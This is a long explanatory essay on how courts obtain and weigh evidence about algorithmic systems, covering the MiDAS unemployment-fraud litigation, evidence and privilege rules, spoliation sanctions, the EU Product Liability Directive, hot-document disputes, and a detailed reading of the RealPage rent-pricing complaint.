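Cen and her co-authors began with a law-and-algorithms casebook, news reports and cases they already knew. They then followed citations and used AI legal-research tools to find more cases. Their main table has 13 entries on subjects from visas to teachers' evaluations, and some entries combine several lawsuits.

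Each entry was marked against ten codes. Three cover arguments that the claimant does not need access: a general description is enough, the developer has already validated the system, or people made the real decisions. Five cover disputes about trade secrets, privacy, the burden of production, the form and cost of access, and the retention of records. The last two record whether outputs alone could distinguish between rival explanations and whether the claimant could test the system independently.

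The main finding is that a claimant must explain why she needs a record before the court will order its disclosure, but often can't do so without having seen it. Cen and colleagues call the result the "privatization of proof" and conclude that it often decides whether a case can proceed. Their cases illustrate the problem well but were chosen partly for their prominence, so they can't show how common it is. The nearest thing to a count is for TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixed DNA samples. Courts refused to order disclosure of its source code in 21 of the 24 criminal proceedings where the parties fought over it.

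One proposal relies on the idea that one kind of access can often replace another. An employer that won't release its source code, for example, might let the claimant run test applications through its hiring software. Judges would weigh the benefit and risk of each request against those of the minimum access needed to reproduce the claim, and accept substitutes that work equally well. This approach makes sense for proving what a system does, though a judge would struggle to put numbers on either side of the comparison. It is less useful for proving purpose, because test applications could show that the software rejects older people, but not why the company wanted it to or whether anyone had noticed.

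### Michigan's missing mailboxes

The study's most detailed example is *Cahoo*, a lawsuit over the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS decided without human involvement whether people had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. The state's auditor later reviewed more than 22,000 of its fraud findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. Five people sued several state officials and the contractors that had worked on the system, including FAST Enterprises.

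Cen and colleagues report that the contractors claimed the decision trees and business rules were trade secrets, and that the court rejected this argument. Their source for the contractors' claim is a request to seal papers, and sealing would mainly have kept the papers from the public. The state's unemployment agency separately cited confidentiality law to withhold claimants' files and a list of about 44,000 affected people, but the court ordered it to produce both.

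Emails were harder to get. In November 2018 FAST served a subpoena on the State of Michigan for eight categories of records, including documents about the decision to let the system judge claims automatically and about every change to its decision trees, including where, why and with whom the change began. Cen and colleagues attribute this request to the plaintiffs, but the order of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* shows that it came from FAST. The source of the request matters because a contractor accused of building an unfair system has good reason to look for proof that its customer asked for it.

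By August 2019 FAST had received 11 emails. The agency said only one FAST employee's mailbox still existed. Some had been lost in 2014, before a related class action began, but others were lost in 2018, after the agency had told staff to preserve records for that case. The agency estimated that checking the state's mailboxes for privileged messages would cost $1.5 million. Judge David Lawson did not accept the cost as a reason for further delay and ordered production within three weeks. He could not tell from the record why the mailboxes had been lost, so he allowed the defendants to question a state technology representative under oath.

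The case settled in 2023 for $180,000, shared among four plaintiffs, so no trial decided who had wanted a system that accused people without human review. The missing emails may have been the best evidence of that.

### Why a company's own words come in

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that its contents are true. Courts generally exclude it, partly because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. But under Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party's own statement is not hearsay when its opponent offers it.

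For a company, the rule covers statements by anyone it authorised to speak on the subject, as well as statements employees make, while employed, about matters within the scope of their jobs. Many older decisions required "speaking authority". In an example from vLex's *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions*, a company's truck driver hits a car and apologises for having been drinking. The older approach would exclude the apology as evidence against the company because nobody had authorised the driver to make admissions, but the modern rule admits it.

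A claimant could therefore use the "fear sells, lol" message against the homeware shop if the person who wrote it worked on the recommender. A court would probably exclude a warehouse worker's theory about the ranking code. The shop could not use this rule to introduce its own flattering memos, but a separate exception for statements of what a speaker intended at the time might cover a design note that reads, "We want people to keep what they buy."

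The vendor's memo is admissible against the vendor, but not automatically against the shop, because the vendor's employees don't speak for its customers. If the vendor read the memo aloud in a training session, the claimant could use it to show what the shop had heard, whether or not the memo was true. She could also use it against the shop as a co-conspirator's statement, but only after persuading the judge that a conspiracy probably existed and that the memo was meant to further it. That is hard in a case about shared pricing software, where the main dispute is usually whether a conspiracy existed.

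The claimant must also authenticate the document, which under Article IX of the Federal Rules of Evidence means producing enough evidence to support a finding that it is what she says it is. A company that handed over a memo from its own files will rarely succeed in arguing that it is fake. Since December 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify the authenticity of electronic records in writing instead of testifying, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Fed. R. Evid. 902*. An authentic design note may still describe a model that the shop retired before the claimant visited.

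Two other rules in the U.S. House of Representatives print of the evidence code affect hot documents and change logs. A judge may exclude a relevant message if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof, and the shop would surely object to "lol" on that ground. A claimant also can't use a later safety fix to prove that the earlier design was defective or the company culpable. If the shop retrained its recommender after her purchase, she might get the change log in discovery but be able to use it at trial only for another purpose, such as proving the change was feasible if the shop denied it.

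### Privilege and protective orders

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts. If the shop's analyst emails the 9% return rate to a lawyer, the email may be privileged, but the shop must still disclose the rate when the other side properly asks for it.

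A company that withholds a document as privileged must describe it well enough for its opponent to challenge the claim, usually in a list called a privilege log. Since 1 December 2025, parties in federal cases have had to discuss at the start of discovery how they will describe withheld documents (Arnold & Porter, *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here*, 2025). In *Cahoo*, the state agency had produced no log after eight months of negotiation, so the judge could not assess its claim.

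Workday withheld bias audits that its in-house lawyers had directed, and argued that privilege protected even the underlying data because a lawyer had chosen which fields to include. The court asked for more briefing before deciding. If that argument succeeded, a company could shield its best evidence of what a system does by having lawyers commission every test. But privilege does not protect communications that further a crime or fraud, and in 2025 a District of Columbia judge applied that exception to advice Meta's lawyers gave about research.

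Courts can speed up document production with two kinds of orders. One provides that handing over a privileged document by mistake does not waive the privilege, so the company can produce records quickly and claw back any privileged ones. The other, a protective order, limits who may see confidential material and what they may do with it.

Terms meant to protect source code can prevent a defendant's expert from reviewing it properly. The maker of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program, offered one defendant's expert access to the source code at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, with handwritten notes only and automatic liability of $1 million for a breach. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court found these terms too burdensome to allow meaningful review and ordered access under a protective order instead. The defence had pointed to a similar program, FST, whose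 source code revealed a decision to ignore some of the DNA data, which nobody could have learned from the published method.

### When the evidence has gone

A company must preserve relevant information once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. It usually does this by issuing a litigation hold, an instruction to staff to stop deleting records. For an AI system, the hold should cover old model versions, settings and output logs as well as messages. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The parties later agreed to narrow that duty.

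If electronic information disappears anyway, federal courts apply Rule 37(e), which EDRM's *Rule 37* sets out with the drafting committee's notes. The rule applies only if the company had a duty to keep the information, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can restore or replace it. What happens next depends on harm and intent:

- If the loss harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. These can include letting the jury hear evidence about the loss.
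- If the company intended to deprive its opponent of the information, the judge may presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or even decide the case against the company.

Even gross negligence is not enough for the second group of measures. The committee reasoned that information lost through negligence might have helped either side. A missing chat is therefore evidence of guilt only if someone got rid of it because of what it might prove.

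Google's chats met that standard in *Epic v. Google*, an antitrust case about its Android app store. Google's system deleted many employee chats after 24 hours unless someone turned history on, and the company left that choice to employees even after the litigation began. The plaintiffs argued that chats were as substantive as email and often more candid, according to Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*. In 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the litigation. He told the jury that it could, but need not, infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case. The jury found for Epic, though it isn't publicly known how much the missing chats influenced the verdict. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025).

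The American Economic Liberties Project's *Amicus Brief*, filed by an antitrust advocacy group, stresses that two other federal judges had reached similar conclusions about Google's conduct. Judge Amit Mehta, in the search case, and Judge Leonie Brinkema, in the advertising technology case, were both critical, but each found Google liable without drawing an adverse inference. In May 2025 plaintiffs in New York sought permission to request an adverse inference, arguing in part that Google had mislabelled sensitive messages as privileged, as Edelman recounts in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*.

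The FTC alleges a similar practice at Amazon. It claims that executives "systematically and intentionally" deleted internal messages using the disappearing-message feature of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and that Amazon destroyed more than two years' worth, from June 2019 to at least early 2022, despite instructions to preserve them. Amazon called the claims "baseless and irresponsible". According to Courthouse News, a spokesperson said the company had voluntarily disclosed its employees' use of Signal, collected conversations from their phones and let FTC staff inspect them. That reply is relevant to intent, since a company trying to hide messages would be less likely to volunteer that they existed, but it doesn't explain what happened to messages that had already disappeared by the time Amazon collected the conversations.

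A court should be especially careful when a record never existed. Idaho's health department had never tested the accuracy or bias of a program that set disabled people's care budgets, so it had no results to produce. Rule 37(e) does not apply to tests that nobody ran. The failure to test may still help prove that the department was careless, but it can't show that anyone knew what a test would have found.

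### Europe's new presumptions

EU law treats equal access to relevant evidence as part of a fair trial, as Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022) note in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*. But most European countries have nothing as broad as US discovery. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expands access to evidence for people injured by defective products, including software. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

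Suppose the homeware shop sells a gas alarm under its own name, and the alarm's trained model fails to recognise a leak. An injured customer must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the shop to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, as far as is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. It may also require the shop to present the evidence in a form she can easily understand.

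If the shop fails to disclose what the court ordered, the court must presume that the alarm was defective. A European court doesn't need to find that the shop meant to hide anything, whereas a US judge must find such intent before imposing the harshest sanctions under Rule 37(e). The European court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the injury, if the customer shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure. The shop can rebut any of these presumptions.

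The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It would not help a customer who merely paid too much because of pricing software, or an applicant rejected by a hiring program because of her age. Its presumptions also do not extend to purpose, because a product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect, whatever its maker intended.

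## Weighing a document and checking it against the system

After a judge admits a document, someone still has to decide how much it proves. In 2008 Adrian Hurditch, who worked on pricing at T-Mobile, emailed a colleague that the company's latest increase in the price of a text message was "colusive [sic] and opportunistic". Customers sued T-Mobile and three other US phone companies that year for fixing the price, and their lawyers eventually built almost the whole case on his email. In *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* (2015), Judge Richard Posner held that the email did not justify a trial. His decision rested largely on who Hurditch was and what he could have known.

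### Six questions about the document

A reader can put the same questions to any internal record before interpreting its wording:

1. Who wrote it, and how much say did that person have over the system?
2. What did the writer know about how the system works?
3. For whom did they write it? People describe the same product differently to a board, a customer and a friend.
4. When did they write it, relative to the design decision? A note from the week before may give the reason for the decision, but one from a year later may be a guess.
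5. What did the writer gain by saying it? It may have helped them win a sale, a budget or an argument.
6. Did anyone act on it?

Lao (2022), in *Reimagining Merger Analysis to Include Intent*, proposes similar tests for what executives write about companies they want to buy. She gives more weight to a statement if a mistake would have hurt the company. An email in which the head of product development urges the head of acquisitions to buy a start-up therefore counts for more than gossip between coworkers. She also checks whether other evidence contradicts the statement, but warns that companies may create contradictory documents to offset a damaging one.

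Hurditch's email is weak evidence by nearly every measure. He was not a senior executive, and there was no evidence that he had ever communicated with anyone at the other phone companies, so he was badly placed to know about a secret agreement. He was complaining to a colleague about a decision the company had already made. In an earlier email he had said that other companies were raising prices but "that doesn't mean we have to follow", an odd remark if the companies had agreed to act together. Economists also use "collusion" to describe firms lawfully following each other's prices without any agreement.

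Hurditch had asked his colleague to delete several of the emails. Posner thought he might simply have wanted to hide his criticism from his bosses, and pointed out that the "colusive" email itself had survived. A jury normally chooses between competing explanations, but a plaintiff who alleges a price-fixing conspiracy needs evidence that tends to rule out independent action, and these emails were consistent with both.

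### Naming the feature to look for

The six questions help a reader decide whether to take a document seriously. To find out whether the system matches the document, the reader has to turn the words into a prediction about the system's behavior.

Suppose the homeware shop rents a pricing tool that several rival shops also use. The vendor's design note reads, "When a competitor cuts a price, hold ours for 14 days. We need to stop the race to the bottom." The first sentence gives a rule for the tool, and the second gives its purpose. If the engineers built what the note describes, the tool should follow rivals' price rises faster than their cuts. The reader should write down this prediction, and what would count against it, before looking at the system. Otherwise almost any odd result can seem to confirm the note.

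There are four places to look:

- **Code.** The version in use on the relevant date should contain the 14-day delay. Experts can check this by reviewing the source code, as in the Yardi case over rent-setting software.
- **Settings.** The vendor's logs may record whether the delay was on by default and which shops turned it off.
- **Experiments.** If the vendor compared the tool with and without the delay, its report may state which result the company counted as a success.
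- **Outputs.** An expert can feed the tool invented prices. Suppose a rival raises the price of a tea towel from $8 to $9, and the tool recommends $8.90 the next day. If the rival instead cuts the price to $7 and the tool stays at $8 for two weeks, it is doing what the note describes.

A trained model may have no line of code that imposes a delay. The expert would then look for something in the training objective that penalises price cuts, and would rely more on the output tests.

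A design note that matches the code and the outputs is strong evidence of purpose, as Coscia's instructions to his programmer were. If the expert doesn't find the planned delay, the vendor may have dropped it. If tests show that the tool holds prices up but nobody at the vendor ever wrote about it, the tests don't establish whether the tool was built to do so.

### The dispute over hot documents

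Some judges and scholars think antitrust courts should pay little attention to what executives say about their rivals. Judge Frank Easterbrook gave the classic statement of this view in *A.A. Poultry Farms, Inc. v. Rose Acre Farms, Inc.* (1989). Rose Acre, an Indiana egg producer, had automated its farms, more than doubled in size and won supermarket chains from its competitors with cheap "specials". Seven rivals accused it of selling below cost to destroy them. They presented evidence that its president, David Rust, had visited a competitor and said, "We are going to run you out of the egg business." The jury awarded $9.3 million, which the law would have tripled, but the trial judge overturned the verdict and the appeals court agreed.

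Easterbrook reasoned that low prices hurt consumers only if the seller can recover its losses later by charging a monopoly price. Rose Acre had no prospect of doing so, because it produced about 1% of the country's eggs and other producers were entering the market and expanding. Rust's threat added no useful evidence, because any firm that competes hard would like its rivals to disappear.

The treasurer, Lois Rust, had said that production costs had nothing to do with Rose Acre's selling prices. The rivals called this a smoking gun, but the judge thought it was evidence against predatory pricing. A firm in a competitive market has to accept the going price whatever its costs, while a predator would watch its costs to see how much it could afford to lose.

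The court held that intent is not a basis for liability, or for inferring liability, in a predatory pricing case under the Sherman Act. Easterbrook accepted that evidence of intent might clarify the economics in rare cases. But he thought searching for it was too expensive and led to too many mistakes, because lawyers "rummage through business records" for lines that will sound aggressive to a jury. Supreme Court precedent required him to treat intent as relevant to the rivals' other claim, under a price discrimination law called the Robinson-Patman Act, but they lost that claim for another reason.

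Manne and Williamson, in *Hot Docs vs. Cold Economics* (2005), extended the argument to business documents in antitrust cases generally. Managers write to make sales, take credit, avoid blame and win over colleagues, so their words may be a poor guide to the market. They also argue that hot documents are too common to separate guilty firms from innocent ones. Even a manager who writes sincerely may be describing a plan that doesn't work.

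Oh (2020), in *Is There Evidence of Antitrust Harm*, reached a similar view of emails from Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google that a House committee had published. An Amazon manager had written of the retailer Diapers.com, "we need to match pricing on these guys no matter what the cost". Oh argued that consumers benefit when one firm undercuts another, and that the emails could not show whether Amazon had sold below cost with a good chance of recovering its losses. She concluded that the documents "on their own prove little" and that readers interpret them according to what they already believe about the companies.

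Lao replies that executives make mistakes but still know their markets better than judges do. When Facebook bought Instagram in 2012, the usual market data suggested little harm, because Instagram sold little advertising and lacked most features of a social network. In his emails, however, Mark Zuckerberg described such companies as young networks that could become "very disruptive" to Facebook. His colleagues gave similar warnings about WhatsApp, and Lao thinks the price Facebook paid for it in 2014 corroborates them. Facebook paid $19 billion, about a tenth of its own market value, although WhatsApp had yet to make a profit.

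The FTC later sued to undo both purchases, and its case centred on more than 400 internal documents, according to the Oman Observer's *Meta did not violate law in Instagram, WhatsApp purchases*. It lost at trial in November 2025. Sullivan & Cromwell explain that the judge required proof that Meta, Facebook's parent company, holds a monopoly today, whatever power it had in 2012 and 2014. Emails from 2012 could show little about how people use their phones now. The judge relied on field experiments, platform outages and India's ban on TikTok, which showed people moving between Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, according to Kellogg Hansen (2025), a law firm that represented Meta. The ruling doesn't refute Lao, who was writing about what officials should have considered when they reviewed the purchases.

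The American Antitrust Institute (2026), an advocacy group, argues in a court brief for a narrower use of such evidence. It says that liability for monopolisation depends on effects, and that statements of intent only help courts interpret the facts, as Justice Brandeis described in *Chicago Board of Trade*. One of its examples is a 2024 appeals ruling against Duke Energy, the dominant wholesale power supplier in the Carolinas. Duke offered a major customer a large discount for the years already under contract if the customer renewed at rates above those a new competitor, NTE, would have charged. Duke's analysis showed that it could charge more than its competitors once the discounted years ended, and its employees had written that the company "need[ed] the NTE train to stop". The court found enough evidence of exclusion for a trial, and said the evidence of intent "bolsters" that conclusion.

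Duke's analysis is the better evidence because it describes a mechanism that a court can check against the contract. Almost any company with a rival could have made the remark about the train.

Others take positions in between. Comanor and Frech (1993), in *Predatory Pricing and the Meaning of Intent*, agree that wanting to harm a rival looks much like wanting to compete, but object that the *Rose Acre* opinion "went further" by ruling out intent altogether. Stucke (2012), in *Is Intent Relevant?*, concludes that intent helps predict effects, though less than some courts and scholars assume.

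That seems about right, and the two camps are partly talking about different documents. David Rust was making a threat, while Zuckerberg was making a forecast that he was about to spend a billion dollars on. The critics also care mostly about whether competition suffered. A failed plan is still evidence of what a company built a system to do, though their warning about exaggeration applies in full.

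### What a boast can prove

Defendants often dismiss their own advertising as puffery, meaning talk too vague to rely on. The homeware shop's "we find what you'll love" is puffery because nobody could measure it and no sensible customer would demand compensation for only liking a product. "Customers keep 95% of what we recommend" is a factual claim, and it is false if they return 9%. The promise at issue in Trivago's advertising, to help people find the cheapest hotel rate, is also specific enough to check.

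A seller's boast can be evidence of purpose even if it is puffery, because the test for puffery is what a buyer could reasonably believe, not what the seller intended. Suppose the pricing vendor tells shops, "We'll end price wars forever." A shop could hardly sue when the next price war began. But the vendor chose to present the tool as a way to stop shops from undercutting each other, which is some evidence that it wanted the tool to do that.

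A vendor's boast about what its tool was built to do is only weak evidence, because a vendor can exaggerate its aims as easily as its results. Manne and Williamson point out that a firm may claim to dominate a market because the claim is useful. The marketing department may also have invented the boast after the engineers had finished. The boast is stronger evidence if the same aim appears in the design note, or if the vendor's trainers taught shops to use the tool that way.

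### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much the type of document can matter. The numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose a reader starts with a 30% belief that the vendor built the pricing tool to hold prices up. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The reader multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier the document would be if the vendor had that purpose than if it did not:

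new odds = old odds × (chance of the document if the vendor had the purpose ÷ chance of it if not)

If 60% of vendors with that purpose would use a slogan about ending price wars, and 40% of vendors without that purpose would too, the ratio is 1.5, which raises the odds to 0.64 and the probability to about 39%. The design note is much harder to explain innocently. If 50% of vendors with the purpose would write a note like it, but only 2% of the others would, the ratio is 25. On its own, the note raises the odds to 10.7 and the probability to about 91%.

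| Belief before reading | After the slogan alone | After the design note alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 57% |
| 30% | 39% | 91% |
| 60% | 69% | 97% |

Oh's remark about prior beliefs applies to the slogan, which barely changes each reader's estimate. The note raises even the sceptic's estimate above 50%, though the readers still disagree.

The six questions help to set the ratio. It should be high if the engineer who designed the rule wrote the note before release and a manager then approved it. It might be little more than 1 if a trainee in another department wrote the same words.

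Multiplying the two ratios would raise the reader's estimate from 30% to about 94%, but only if the documents are independent evidence. If a copywriter took the slogan from the design note, the slogan adds almost no evidence beyond the note.

### What a large search does to the odds

The ratio of 25 applies to a document the reader would have examined regardless of its contents, such as the tool's approved design note, but not to the worst line that lawyers could find in an archive.

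Suppose one innocent document in 100,000 sounds damning because somebody joked, boasted or chose a word badly. A search of a million documents from a vendor that never wanted to hold prices up would yield about ten of these. If the documents are independent, the chance of finding at least one is above 99.99%. The lawyers would almost certainly find one at a guilty vendor too, so merely finding one has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the reader who started at 30% should stay there.

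Far more than ten damning lines would mean more, unless one sarcastic engineer wrote most of them. The reader therefore needs to know how many documents the lawyers searched and how they chose the ones they quote. The content also matters. If a damning line describes a 14-day delay, an expert can test the system for that delay, and the result does not depend on how the lawyers found the line.

Companies can also influence what evidence exists. The American Antitrust Institute cites reporting by The Markup that Google told employees in training materials not to write "market", "barriers to entry" or "network effects", and to write "User Preference for Google Search" instead of "market share". If a company with this training would have no damning documents whatever its purpose, their absence should hardly change our estimate of that purpose. When a company gave no such training and kept its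 messages, the absence of damning evidence is at least modest evidence of innocence, so the institute goes too far in saying that such absence proves nothing.

### Common misreadings

A quotation can mislead without its context. In February 2012 Zuckerberg emailed a colleague about buying companies such as Instagram, and neutralising competition was among the reasons he discussed. In a follow-up he wrote that he "didn't mean to imply" that Facebook was buying them to stop them from competing. Anyone who quotes the first email should quote the second, though even Oh, who is sympathetic to the company, thinks the follow-up sounds like someone who has just been lectured by his general counsel. According to NewsNation's *Meta prevails in historic FTC antitrust case*, Zuckerberg testified at trial that he had written the emails early in the process and that they did not capture his full interest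 in Instagram, but by then he had an obvious reason to play them down.

Judges' words can be distorted in the same way. In a 1985 case about ski tickets, the Supreme Court used the phrase "attempting to exclude rivals on some basis other than efficiency" in a passage about effects on consumers. A 2025 appeals court opinion replaced "attempting" with "intended". The American Antitrust Institute argues that a trial judge then mistook the phrase for a requirement to prove the defendant's state of mind.

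A document may concern a different product, market or version from the one in dispute. When the US government tried to stop a merger between two makers of drilling equipment, it relied on a memo in which an executive at one of them, Tamrock, said the deal would let the company "manipulate the market more effectively". Manne and Williamson recount that the trial judge found the executive was concerned with the world market, particularly places such as the Soviet Union and China, and not with the small US market at issue. Such a mismatch is easier to miss with software, because a vendor may sell two tools under one brand and update both every week. The reader should match the document to the version the customer used on the relevant date.

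Engineers propose many features that nobody builds, and some that the company releases but leaves switched off. The release log should show whether the 14-day delay reached customers. If it didn't, the design note is still evidence of what its author wanted, but the reason for dropping the delay may be more informative. A manager might have cancelled it because shops ought to compete on price, or because a simpler rule kept prices higher, and those reasons would be evidence of different purposes.

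## RealPage's rent-setting software, document by document

In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and a group of states sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In January 2025 they added six large landlords as defendants: Camden, Cortland, Cushman & Wakefield, Greystar, LivCor and Willow Bridge. The Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), a notice in the Federal Register of 5 December 2025, reprints the amended complaint. The government's lawyers quote sales pitches, training sessions, internal guidance and testimony, and often describe the software feature that those quotations seem to explain.

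The government alleges that RealPage and the landlords agreed to share confidential data and to use software that aligned their rents, and that RealPage monopolised the market for such software. Its account of how the software works is also an allegation. RealPage could easily expose an invented quotation, so the quoted words are more reliable than the government's interpretation of them. But the government chose which lines to quote, and several of them are subject to the dispute over how much hot documents prove.

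### How the software sets a rent

RealPage's older program, YieldStar, and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), share much of their code and together price about 3 million apartments. The company also sold Lease Rent Options (LRO), which relies mainly on information about competitors that landlords type in themselves. According to the complaint, AIRM arrives at a rent in six steps:

1. **Training.** RealPage trains AIRM's models of supply and demand on millions of signed leases, applications and renewals that landlords do not publish. It retrains them three or four times a year and applies the same learned parameters to every client. YieldStar has no such step.
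2. **Peer selection.** For each floor plan, such as a building's one-bedroom apartments, the program finds similar floor plans nearby with similar rents. From their signed leases it calculates a smoothed minimum and maximum rent, which form the market range.
3. **Forecast.** Every night the program predicts vacancies and applications, and checks whether the building is signing leases at the expected pace.
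4. **Elasticity curve.** The program estimates how many leases the building would gain or lose at each possible rent.
5. **Floor-plan price.** If leasing is off pace, or the peers' rents have moved, the program recommends a new rent and uses the curve to decide how large the change should be. Each morning the property manager accepts the recommendation, keeps the previous day's rent or overrides it.
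6. **Unit price.** The program adjusts the floor-plan price for each apartment, allowing for its view, how long it has stood empty, and the start date and length of the lease.

Suppose a one-bedroom floor plan rents for $2,000 and its peers rent for $1,800 to $2,400, which puts it a third of the way up the range. If the peers' rents rise by 5%, the range becomes $1,890 to $2,520, and the floor plan's rent has to rise to $2,100 to stay a third of the way up. The program can recommend an increase like this even if the building is signing as many leases as expected.

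Most of these steps would be useful to a landlord even if no competitor used RealPage. The government objects to the use of data from competitors' confidential leases and to several rules that push the recommended rent up.

### The sales pitch

RealPage often told landlords that "a rising tide raises all ships". Its vice president of revenue management advisory services explained the slogan by saying that there was "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in competing in a way that kept the industry down, and that landlords who used the software would "likely move in unison versus against each other". Without that explanation, the slogan would prove little, since it could simply mean that a strong rental market helps everyone. In 2020 the vice president noted "eerily similar" trends at competing properties that used YieldStar, and he acknowledged that the program had contributed to rising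 market rents.

His explanation fits the rule that keeps a building at the same point in the market range. In the example, the rent went up by $100 only because the peers' rents had gone up. If the peers use the software too, the buildings' recommendations may respond to one another, and the Department of Justice alleges that this feedback pushes rents up. But the same rule could also lower a building's rent when its peers' rents fall, so the slogan can't show that the software was meant only to raise rents.

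RealPage also told prospective clients that they could outperform their properties' competitors by 2–7%. Landlords can't all beat the local average, but this promise is compatible with the slogan if users gain more than non-users while everyone gains something. In the local markets that the government identified using RealPage's own boundaries, the two programs' penetration ranged from about 26% to 69%, so there were usually plenty of non-users to beat. A landlord who bought the software to do better than its rivals was engaging in ordinary competition. The 2–7% figure is therefore better evidence of why landlords bought the software than of a plan to align their rents.

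In another pitch, RealPage said its tool "helps curb" two instincts landlords have in a weak market, "dramatically lowering price" and holding the price while apartments stand empty. The government treats this as a promise to stop landlords cutting rents, but a tool that curbed the second instinct would sometimes recommend a cut. RealPage has more trouble explaining the next line, where it promises to keep "driving every possible opportunity to increase price" even in the worst conditions.

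### What RealPage taught its customers

In a YieldStar training session, RealPage told a client that the elasticity measure helped decide how far to "stretch and pull pricing", so "we may have a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase for that day". Suppose the software predicts ten new leases at $2,000, $2,010 or $2,050, but only nine at $2,080. A cautious manager might add $10, while the program can recommend adding $50 because it predicts no lost leases at that rent. Each new tenant on a one-year lease then pays $480 more over the year than with a $10 increase.

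The training is good evidence of what the curve was for, because RealPage was teaching a customer how to use it. It is weaker evidence of coordination, since any seller would like to know the highest price they can charge without losing a sale. The government answers that landlords in a competitive market would have to guess that price, and that renters benefit because guessing makes landlords cautious. That argument depends on where the data came from, which the remark about $50 doesn't show.

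RealPage also taught clients to "eliminate concessions", such as a free month's rent. One of its presentations showed that the share of apartments offering them fell from about 30% in 2013 to under 15% in 2023. The advice had a technical reason, since the programs work less well with irregular discounts. A stronger rental market may also have contributed to the decline.

One exchange with a client is more revealing than the more quotable ones because it gives RealPage's reason for a specific setting. The client asked why RealPage had compared its property with peers more than 100 miles away when there were suitable ones within five miles. RealPage replied that without the distant peers, the property would be at the top of its market and it would be harder for AIRM to recommend increases. An expert could test this by restoring the nearby peers and running the program again. The exchange concerns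 only one client, so it can't show how often RealPage did this.

### Switching on auto-accept

Auto-accept applies a recommendation without waiting for the property manager, as long as the change is within set limits. The default limits were 3% a day and 8% a week, though landlords could change them or turn the feature off.

RealPage's onboarding guidance instructed staff to confirm that auto-accept was "on". Internal AIRM training described how to build clients' trust until they let auto-accept run "with very wide parameters", which the training equated with accepting every recommendation. Advisers were to persuade reluctant clients to switch the feature on with limits of 0%, at which it would accept no changes. The government says this changed the question from whether to use auto-accept to how far to widen its limits.

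Another option, partial auto-accept, applies when a recommendation exceeds the limit. Suppose the rent is $2,000, the program recommends a 5% increase to $2,100, and the daily limit is 4%. Ordinary auto-accept would not approve the increase, but partial auto-accept would raise the rent by the 4% allowed, to $2,080.

Rejecting a recommendation took more work than accepting one. A manager could accept many at once but had to reject each one separately, with "specific business commentary." A RealPage adviser reviewed the reasons and could take a disagreement to the manager's boss.

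RealPage's guidance closely matches its software. The company wanted clients to follow its recommendations, and it designed the defaults and the morning routine to encourage that. But a vendor might want this because it trusts its product, or because customers who rely on a product rarely cancel. The documents are strong evidence that RealPage wanted landlords to delegate pricing, but they don't show that it wanted their rents to move together.

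### How often landlords followed the recommendations

RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted if the final floor-plan price is within 1% of it. By that measure, landlords accepted 40–50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. The government prefers wider bands. Nearly 60% of final prices were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%.

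RealPage's measure can miss cases in which the software set the rent by itself. With the same recommendation of $2,100 and the default daily limit of 3%, partial auto-accept raises the rent from $2,000 to $2,060, which is 1.9% below the recommendation. The company's definition would count that as a rejection, even though nobody rejected the recommendation. One RealPage employee thought the gap between the recommendation and the final price was a better guide to the software's influence than a count of acceptances.

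The 5% band, by contrast, can include prices set by managers who ignored the recommendation. If the program recommends $2,060 and the manager keeps the rent at $2,000 anyway, the final price is still within 3% of the recommendation. Rents often change little from one day to the next, so many prices would fall inside the band even if nobody read the recommendations. The 85% figure would be more informative with a baseline, such as how often the previous day's rent was already within 5% of the recommendation.

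Rejecting a recommendation doesn't necessarily help renters. At a RealPage user meeting in 2021, one participant said they were setting rents above YieldStar's recommendation at about a third of their properties. The figures show that landlords often departed from the exact recommendation, but not in which direction, or how far the software moved rents.

### The guardrails

The most important part of the complaint concerns RealPage's "guardrails", rules that override the model's ordinary calculation. They are part of the specified objective, so an expert could check them in the code. The government alleges that they are deliberately lopsided and can block a rent cut even when the ordinary calculation would produce one. If so, they are strong evidence of purpose, because a landlord acting alone has little reason to want a rule that costs it money.

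The **hard floor** stops the program from recommending a rent below the bottom of the market range. Recommendations can exceed the top of the range. If peer buildings charge between $1,800 and $2,400, the program could recommend $2,450, but it could not recommend $1,750 even for a building with many empty apartments.

**Revenue protection** starts when the program predicts that a building can't fill its target number of apartments. The program then lowers the target and searches for the rent that brings in the most money from fewer tenants. Clients could not turn this feature off. In June 2023, a landlord with too many empty apartments in the busy season complained that "something in your model is broken". RealPage explained that the model predicted more revenue from leasing "fewer units at higher prices".

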